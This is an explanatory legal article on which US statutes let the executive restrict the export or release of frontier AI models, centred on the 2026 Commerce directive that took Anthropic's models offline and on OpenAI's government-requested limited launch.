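# Executive authority over AI model exports and directives to AI developers

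## What an AI export or release directive is

An AI export or release directive is a binding government instruction, backed by a legal penalty, that limits who may use an AI developer's model or when the developer may release it. Governments also make requests, which a developer may lawfully refuse even under pressure. Directives and requests can look the same to outsiders because in both cases a company announces that fewer people than planned will get its newest product. The models involved are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

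In the main example so far, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to deny foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the order the most significant US step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the request of officials, without an order.

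### How a model reaches its users

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A government's ability to control the model depends on where the weights are stored and who can access them.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers that it owns or rents. A government can treat the weights as sensitive technology and require a licence before the developer sends them abroad or gives a foreign employee access to them. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein regards weights as the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also points out that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would affect staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent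 residents, perhaps including the researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worried the government.

Customers use a closed model over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send questions to another's. The model runs on the provider's servers, which send back only the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government can control access through the provider, which can close customers' accounts. API access can therefore be stopped quickly. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 p.m. and had both models offline within hours. But it is hard to cut off only some customers when the order depends on a fact the provider doesn't record, such as nationality. A government could instead restrict only particular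 answers, such as working code for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein treats such outputs as a separate target. Whether this narrower control would be enough depends on how well the provider's filters work.

Some developers release open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so an order to the developer after release comes too late. A government can still act before publication, or restrict what its own agencies and companies use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had left open models out of its framework for testing advanced AI before release, and that the framework says nothing in it restricts such models after release. Much of the concern about open models is about Chinese ones. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in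 Washington's "good graces", which Chinese developers have no reason to care about.

Governments can also regulate the chips that train and run models. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls civilian technology exports, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule binds chip sellers and data centres and places no requirements on what developers do with their models, but it belongs to the same body of law.

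### From statute to request

A US official who wants to restrict a model can use several kinds of instrument, which differ in who makes them and whom they bind.

Congress passes statutes, and the one behind civilian export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Agencies write regulations using power that a statute has given them. Under ECRA, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An agency need not use all the power it holds. The EAR's part on scope describes only how far BIS has exercised its authority, and leaves the outer limits of that authority to the statutes. A restriction can therefore fail because Congress never granted the power or because BIS has not yet written a rule that uses it.

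Agencies normally publish a draft regulation and take comments before it binds anyone, but they can move faster. BIS issued the November chip rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect on the day it was published and was open for comments for 60 days afterwards.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that these orders carry a number, appear in the government's official journal and cite the president's authority for them. The most relevant here is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, President Donald Trump told several departments to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before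 releasing it to other trusted partners. A model is covered if it passes a threshold of cyber capability that officials set through a classified process. The order's duties fall on officials, and a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. Trump added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing scheme.

Officials finished the framework by its August deadline. They did not publish it, although The Next Web reported that the document itself is not classified.

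BIS can act far more directly by sending a single company an is-informed letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for stated transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a draft or public comment. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the 12 June letter to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg report that appeared as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This threat made the letter a directive. Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening but disputed the reasons for it, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

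A company can refuse a request without penalty. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it described the arrangement as a short-term step and argued against making it the long-term default. The White House later cleared a wider launch, which OpenAI set for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

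A directive differs from a request in that a developer faces legal consequences for refusing it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has said that officials first asked Anthropic to repair a weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. If that account is right, a request became a directive within three days of the model's release. There is little evidence that OpenAI agreed later that month because it feared a similar letter. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on its release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

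Governments can also pressure a developer as a customer. A supply-chain risk designation lets the US government exclude a supplier from federal contracts on security grounds, but it does not order the developer to change or withdraw a model. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

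### Export, licence, foreign person, deemed export

Export law has its own vocabulary, and some of the words mean more than they do in ordinary speech.

To export is to send a controlled item out of the country. The item may be physical, as when a US company ships advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia, or it may be software or technical knowledge, which can be sent by e-mail. Orders in this field usually also cover "reexport", meaning onward shipment from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer", meaning a change of user or use within a foreign country.

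A licence is the government's permission for a stated transaction. Under the November rule, the chip company in the example needs one before it ships to Malaysia, unless the chips are going to a business whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the parties meet certain reporting conditions. For a company already serving customers without a licence, the requirement works as a ban from the moment it takes effect, though the company can apply for a licence. Officials can also narrow the requirement without removing it. On 26 June, Lutnick waived the requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations and kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

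A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. Living in the country doesn't change this, so a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa is a foreign person until they receive a green card. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* also exempt refugees and people with asylum.

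A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States shares controlled technology, or the source code of controlled software, with a foreign person who is also there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country. For example, an American who transfers infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may need the same permission as for a transfer in China, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* guidance. Boston College's *Key Definitions* says a demonstration, a spoken briefing or a site visit can be enough. If the recipient has held several nationalities, the EAR use the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

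Letting a foreign engineer at a US laboratory work directly with a model's weights is probably a release of technology. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreign customer who types a question and reads the reply has received an export, and much of the dispute over the 12 June letter is about this disagreement.

### The US bodies involved

No single office is in charge. The main ones are these:

- The Commerce Department oversees trade and technology policy, and its Secretary signed the 12 June letter.
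- BIS, inside Commerce, writes the EAR, decides on licences and issues is-informed letters.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also inside Commerce, tests frontier models with their developers before release. In June 2026 officials told it to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy and was one of the two offices that approached OpenAI.
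- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's signals-intelligence agency. Under Executive Order 14409 its director determines which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Defense Department buys AI for the armed forces and made the supply-chain designation.

An office without the legal power to act sometimes acts before the one that has it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that he was the contact when Amazon raised its concerns about Anthropic's safeguards. The same newsletter described a clash between Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over how involved the Treasury should be.

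Two name changes can confuse readers of the official documents. The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War, as the federal appeals court in Washington noted in an order reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, US rules now use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For example, the November chip rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors", which are the same chips as before. The sections below use "AI" and "Defense Department".

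### Main events of 2026

Accounts give different dates for the supply-chain designation because it came in stages. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March, and the department notified Anthropic on 4 March, according to the appeals court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

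| Date | Event | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 4 March | The Defense Department designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Procurement finding | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary pre-release access | Executive order | Federal Register |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic takes both offline | Directive | Anthropic |
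| 26 June | Commerce lifts the requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Directive, partly lifted | Axios |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | Request | OpenAI |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models, and access returns on 1 July | Directive, fully lifted | Anthropic |
| 4 August | White House staff review the finished testing framework with companies but do not publish it | Voluntary framework | Axios |
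| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the supply-chain designation by two votes to one | Court ruling | Reuters |
| 19 November | The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect | Regulation | Bureau of Industry and Security |

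## Which legal powers the US executive can use

A president can give orders to a private company only under a power granted by an act of Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman had ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could stop them. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either. They called the Act's procedure too slow for the crisis and relied instead on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief. The Court held by six votes to three that those powers did not allow him to seize the mills.

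An executive order does not add to these powers, but it can put a statutory power to use, for example by declaring an emergency that a statute requires or by delegating the president's authority to an agency. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing framework for frontier models, does not try to use a statutory power to regulate model releases. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly block an attempt to base mandatory licensing on it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support government approval of frontier models before release, but also expect that agencies would need new legislation to require it.

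Congress has not passed a law specifically for restricting AI models, so officials who want to restrict one must rely on statutes written for trade, foreign emergencies and military supply.

### The Export Control Reform Act

The government used the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) against Anthropic in June 2026. ECRA requires the least preparation, and the president does not have to declare an emergency to use it. Section 4812 of title 50 of the US Code gives the president control over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction, whether by US or foreign persons. Congress's statement of policy allows controls on items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security, and controls that significantly further US foreign policy. Officials are supposed to consider the effect on the US economy first.

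The Act covers model weights sent abroad, but whether it covers API access is disputed. It does not cover a purely domestic release, such as an American company serving an American customer in the United States, because nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything.

Under a second branch of the Act, the president controls what US persons do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services, whether or not anything is exported. BIS could use this branch to stop an American company from running a model for a foreign intelligence agency, without first deciding whether a model's answer is an export. It would be much harder to use against foreign customers in general, because most have no connection with these weapons or services.

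BIS usually acts by putting an item on a published control list. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item that is subject to the EAR, based on who will use it or for what purpose. ECRA exempts BIS from most ordinary rulemaking procedure, so BIS can impose a requirement quickly, including by letter to one company. Such letters usually concern particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

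A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The statute sets the maximum at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government raises the dollar figure each year for inflation. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which may be worse than the fine for a developer with customers abroad.

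Before 2026, BIS had placed only narrow controls on AI software. In January 2020 it required a licence to export software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite imagery. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a control-list entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review notes, so BIS had no entry for frontier model weights when it wrote to Anthropic a year later.

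### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US economic sanctions. The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from outside the United States, and declare a national emergency over it. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" (quoted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Supreme Court, 2026). This power covers imports, exports and domestic dealings, as long as there is such a foreign interest.

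Anyone under US jurisdiction must obey an IEEPA order. The maximum criminal penalty is the same as under ECRA, a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The president must renew the emergency every year and report to Congress.

Under IEEPA, unlike export law, a president could ban an American company from serving a model through an API to customers in a sanctioned country without having to show that the customers receive the underlying technology. Treasury's sanctions office has long restricted services as well as goods, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review. A practical drawback is that the office has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, according to the same article.

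IEEPA also has an exception that ECRA lacks. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exception applies regardless of medium and covers, for example, publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. It does not protect material that certain export-control or espionage laws already restrict.

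How the Berman Amendment applies to AI models is unsettled. Treasury's regulations protect only material that already exists when the transaction takes place. A chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks, so the answer may not be protected even if it closely resembles a publication, as an answer about medieval history does. Model weights exist beforehand, but they are a working program, which makes them less like a book or a film. The company Legion Legaltech has argued in a lawsuit against the June directive that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. That argument faces an extra difficulty because Commerce relied on ECRA, to which the Berman Amendment does not apply.

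Courts have applied the exception to an online service before. In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to try to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and two federal judges blocked the restrictions that autumn because they found that the videos users exchange are probably informational materials. Congress later passed a statute that named TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) on AI mostly to restrict investment. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from some investments in Chinese AI companies, depending partly on how much computing power the companies use to train their models. In January 2024, Commerce also proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models.

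#### The 2026 tariff ruling

Learning Resources, a tariff case the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, is relevant to how broadly IEEPA can be read. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to tax imports from nearly every country. The government argued that the Act's power to "regulate" importation allowed this. The Court held 6–3 that this power does not include imposing tariffs.

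The decision does not remove the power to prohibit exports, because the statute grants it expressly. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the dissenters' statement that neither the plaintiffs nor the majority disputed the president's power to impose import quotas or total embargoes in an emergency. The decision would therefore not invalidate a ban on serving a model to a hostile country.

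A president would find it harder to use IEEPA as a general licensing law for AI. The official summary of the majority's reasoning describes the Act's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors "engaged in foreign commerce". An American company serving American customers is not engaged in foreign commerce. The majority also gave weight to the fact that no president had found a tariff power in the Act in almost 50 years, and a challenger could make a similar point about a power over domestic software releases. A licence that required the developer to pay the government a share of its revenue would be even closer to what the Court rejected.

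Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it grants a power of great economic and political importance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, for himself and two others, that the doctrine also applies to emergency statutes. Three more justices reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text. That narrower reasoning therefore binds lower courts, although a challenger to an AI order would cite both.

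An order can also have large effects before a court strikes it down. The lower courts that ruled against the tariffs paused their decisions, and the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. Some of the tariffs lasted about a year, which at the pace of 2026 is enough time for several generations of frontier models.

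### Executive Order 13873

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, declares an emergency under IEEPA over foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit transactions in such technology. IEEPA's penalties and limits apply to the order.

The order applies only if the supplier is owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". Commerce's regulations name China and Russia, among others. The Secretary must also find an undue risk of sabotage, a risk of catastrophic effects on infrastructure or the digital economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security. In a case about a particular company, Commerce normally makes an initial finding and gives the parties 30 days to respond before making a final one.

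Harvard Law Review rejects the order as a possible basis for the Anthropic restrictions because the order is meant to keep dangerous technology out of the country. Commerce has used it that way, banning sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and issuing a rule in January 2025 against certain Chinese and Russian parts in connected cars.

However, the order could apply to a Chinese model used by Americans. Commerce could prohibit US companies from buying access to the model or installing it on their own servers, even for purely domestic use. The government would have to deal with the Berman Amendment, as it did in the TikTok cases, and it would have little practical control over weights people had already downloaded.

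### The Defense Production Act

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act of 1950 to get things made and delivered. It works mainly inside the country, so it seems an obvious answer to the problem of American customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes three titles still in use. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Title III pays for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes definitions, powers to collect information, and rules for voluntary agreements with industry.

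Title I also allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities, and this is the part of the title that the executive would have to use to restrict a model. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the United States during the pandemic, by requiring exporters to get its approval before shipping them. But the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met in another way without serious disruption to that market. Unlike masks in a pandemic, a model that the government wants fewer people to use because it is dangerous does not fit these conditions, since one customer's use of it does not leave the armed forces short.

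Officials cannot use the Act today to take over a developer's weights or servers. Title II once allowed the government to requisition property, and in 1951 Congress added a power to condemn it. The notes to the official text of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) show that the title ended in 1953 and that Congress later repealed it.

The maximum criminal penalty under Title I is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, which is small compared with the penalties under the other statutes. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that ignored the court would face much more serious consequences. The Act shields companies from liability for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

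#### The 2023 reporting order

So far, the government has used the Act on AI developers mainly to collect information. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 relied on it to require reports from companies developing very powerful models. Until Commerce set a different threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

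The legal basis was the Act's power to obtain information, which extends to studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Biden did not claim a power to block releases, and a developer that filed its reports could publish a model with poor test results. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised it. The statute did not change, so a president could demand similar reports again while the Act is in force.

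#### When the Act expires

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Many official documents give an earlier date. Congress had moved the deadline from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It then moved the deadline to 11 December in section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September. Trump signed the law on 2 September, a date inferred from GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

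The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts a few sections from expiry, including the protection for companies that comply and the rules on voluntary agreements. Title I's powers over contracts and allocation would lapse.

A bill to renew the Act until September 2031 would also narrow it. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.

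### The Arms Export Control Act

The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons and other military items. It lets the president control the import and export of "defense articles and defense services" and decide what belongs on the US Munitions List (22 U.S.C. § 2778). The State Department runs the system. The president can use these controls without an emergency, but only for items on the list.

No category of the US Munitions List is written for general-purpose AI models. The State Department could add one, or temporarily place a model in the catch-all category for items not listed elsewhere. Under its regulations, the department considers whether an item gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in military networks might meet that test, but it would be an unusual defence article because most of its customers might use it for civilian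 tasks such as writing e-mails and office software.

If a model went on the list, the controls would be stricter than Commerce's. Sending the weights abroad or giving them to a foreign engineer in California would require State Department authorisation. The arms rules also cover services, including helping foreign persons use a defence article, and the government could argue that API access is such a service. The developer would have to register with the State Department even if it never exported anything, but it would not need a licence to serve American customers in the United States. Criminal penalties again reach $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation, and civil penalties can exceed $1.2 million.

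The closest precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish his own program. He sued, and a federal district court agreed that the code was speech. Mark and Scher say that the Ninth Circuit, on appeal, distinguished code that people read from code that only a machine executes, but that its decision is not binding precedent. They conclude that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. In 1996, during the case, President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Putting a commercial AI model on the munitions list would go in the opposite direction.

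### One order under each power

Suppose government testers find that a new model from a US company can break into hospital networks. The company serves the model over an API from a data centre in Virginia. Officials want it switched off for everyone tonight, and the company refuses. Its customers include a hospital in Ohio whose staff are all American, a bank in Toronto, and a German researcher who lives in Boston on a temporary visa.

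Under ECRA, BIS could send a letter that evening requiring a licence for foreign access. The bank and the researcher would lose access to the model if API access counts as an export or a release of technology. The letter could not cover the hospital. In June Anthropic switched off its American customers too, because it could not tell them apart from foreign ones. A company that had checked its customers' citizenship in advance could obey the letter and keep serving the hospital. ECRA can therefore cause a complete shutdown only while the developer cannot tell foreign users from American ones.

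IEEPA would take longer, because the president would have to declare an emergency or find an existing one that fits. The threat would have to come mainly from abroad, for example from foreign hackers using the model. The bank and the researcher are foreign nationals with an interest in their own accounts, so the president could try to block their access, and they could invoke the Berman Amendment in response. No foreign national has an interest in the hospital's account. Government lawyers might argue that the developer's foreign shareholders have an interest in everything it owns. But that reading would bring nearly every large American company under the Act's emergency powers, and after Learning Resources a court would probably want much clearer language from Congress.

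Executive Order 13873 fails for all three customers, because the supplier is American and no foreign adversary controls it.

The Defense Production Act covers a developer's domestic dealings, such as those with an Ohio hospital, but the powers it gives officials are limited. They could demand the developer's test results. They could also place a priority contract to have the model search government systems for flaws. If that contract used enough of the developer's computing capacity, other customers might have to wait, but the developer could still sell whatever capacity was left. An allocation order to stop serving civilians would require a finding that the model was scarce, which conflicts with the government's complaint that too many people can use it.

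To use arms-export law, the executive would first have to put the model on the munitions list. The State Department could then stop the developer from giving the weights to the bank or the researcher, and perhaps from giving them API access. The hospital would again be unaffected.

That leaves the president's constitutional powers. The government could argue that an imminent cyberattack is more urgent than a steel strike, but in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

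None of these powers clearly allows the executive to order the model withdrawn from the hospital. Officials could ask the company to withdraw it, pressure the company through federal purchasing, or ask Congress for a new law. Even a new law would raise free speech questions, because people use models to write. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a requirement for approval before release if it had proper procedural safeguards.

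| | ECRA | IEEPA | Executive Order 13873 | Defense Production Act | Arms Export Control Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | National security or foreign policy reasons, no emergency | Declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Technology from a foreign adversary that poses an undue or unacceptable risk | National defence need, with extra findings to control civilian distribution | Item on the US Munitions List |
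| **Whom it binds** | Anyone handling items under US jurisdiction, and US persons in some weapons and intelligence work | Anyone under US jurisdiction, where a foreign interest exists | Anyone under US jurisdiction dealing in the technology | Companies in the United States | Makers, exporters and importers of defence articles, and providers of defence services |
| **Model weights** | Yes, if exported or released to a foreign person | Probably, subject to the informational-materials exception | Only a foreign adversary's | Reports on them, but no seizure | Only after listing |
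| **API access** | Disputed | Probably for foreign customers, subject to the same exception | Only to a foreign adversary's model | Priority for government use, but no clear power to ban | Possibly, as a defence service, after listing |
| **Purely domestic release by a US company** | No | No, unless courts accept a very broad reading of "interest" | No | Reports and priority contracts, but no clear power to stop it | No, apart from registration |
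| **Procedure** | Published rule or letter to one company | Emergency declaration, reports to Congress, yearly renewal | Initial finding, 30 days to respond, final finding | Presidential or delegated order | Listing, registration and State Department licence |
| **Maximum criminal penalty** | $1 million and 20 years | $1 million and 20 years | Same as IEEPA | $10,000 and one year | $1 million and 20 years |
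| **Use on AI** | Satellite-imagery software, a rescinded rule on weights, the June 2026 letter | Investment in Chinese AI | Possible use against Chinese models | Developer reports under the 2023 order, revoked in 2025 | Encryption in the 1990s is the nearest precedent |
| **Expiry** | None | None, but each emergency needs yearly renewal | Depends on renewal of the emergency | 11 December 2026 for most powers | None |

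## Deciding whether access to a model is an export

Commerce can use export law against the bank in Toronto or the German researcher in Boston only if their use of a model is an export, or a release of technology to a foreign person. In its 12 June letter to Anthropic the department claimed that access is an export, which a customer's lawsuit disputes. Nothing in the EAR settles the question directly, so lawyers apply the general definitions in order:

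1. Is the thing an item subject to the EAR?
2. Is it technology, software or neither?
3. Has someone already published it?
4. Has anyone sent it abroad or released it to a foreign person?

The answers differ for a model's weights, for API access and for a single reply from the model.

### Items and services

The EAR cover nearly all items that are in the United States or of US origin. An item is a commodity (a physical good), software or technology, but not a service. In January 2009 BIS applied this distinction to cloud computing in an advisory opinion, a written answer about how its rules apply. It concluded that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

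Weights are a file that someone can copy and carry away, so they easily qualify as an item. API access looks more like a service, because the provider does the computing and the customer gets the result. The model's reply is text or code, and whether it counts as an item depends on its content.

Commerce's letter named the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, not their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time the department has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. "Model" in the letter could mean the file, the running service or both, and only the file is clearly an item.

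### Technology or software

ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology. The plans for a jet engine are one example. Software means programs, whether in source code, which programmers write and read, or object code, which computers run.

Weights fit neither definition neatly. They are numbers rather than instructions, and an engineer cannot read them like a plan. But nobody can run the model without them, so they are arguably information necessary to use it. BIS took that view in January 2025, when it put weights in a technology entry on its control list. Rozenshtein also treats them as technology, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release.

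The classification of model weights matters most for foreign staff. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. A laboratory could argue that weights resemble object code, since both are files that machines run and people cannot interpret. If a court agreed, a foreign engineer in California could work with the weights without a licence. BIS's 2025 classification counts against this argument, but BIS has since deleted the entry.

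The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology does not necessarily refer to AI models. Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters were not thinking of systems like Claude.

If API access is only a service, it is neither technology nor software, but the model's replies may be one or the other. Working code is software, and instructions for building a controlled device may be technology. A summary of French history is neither, because nobody needs it to make or use an item.

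### Published material

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes technology and software that the public can obtain without restrictions on sharing them. This description fits weights that anyone can download from a public website and share, but not weights that stay on the developer's servers.

Harvard Law Review suggests that this section gave Anthropic "a plausible out", because it excludes widely disseminated software. The argument is weak if the controlled item is the weights, because many people could buy access to Fable but none of them received the file. The exclusion is more useful for a model's replies. If a reply only repeats what is in public textbooks, the information is outside the EAR even when the provider sends it abroad.

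### Sending and releasing

Sending an item abroad is an export. A deemed export depends on a "release", a term that BIS narrowed in a 2016 rule to require that the technology be revealed. BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

A developer that copies its weights to a server in Ireland has sent them abroad. If it lets a foreign engineer in California open and study them, it has probably released them. A customer who types a question neither receives nor sees the weights. But the customer does receive the reply, so a reply that contains controlled technology could itself be an export.

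Most goods exported from the United States do not need a licence. Even if API access counts as an export, a company may therefore still serve most of its foreign customers without one, unless a listing, a rule on uses or users, or a letter from BIS requires it.

### Why API access is probably not an export

BIS's past practice is the best evidence. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, to support the position that using cloud software remotely is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. According to Wiley, BIS held that a company could host commercial or dual-use (civilian and military) software on a US server and let people abroad use it, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and all three were still on BIS's website when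 Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June 2026, more than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

An ordinary chatbot customer meets the conditions in those opinions, except perhaps when a reply contains something controlled. But the opinions are interpretations, which BIS can change without an act of Congress. They also concern conventional software, and Commerce could argue that a program that writes new exploits on request is different from a spreadsheet on a remote server. That would be a new reading of the rules, which becomes harder to defend the longer companies have relied on the old one.

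The 2016 explanation of "release" supports the same conclusion and is harder to set aside, because BIS gave it while making a regulation. Harvard Law Review calls treating an exchange of prompts and replies as a release of the model's technology "a considerable stretch". If that is right, Commerce had no power to cut off foreign customers inside the United States, because giving them access there counts as an export only if it releases technology.

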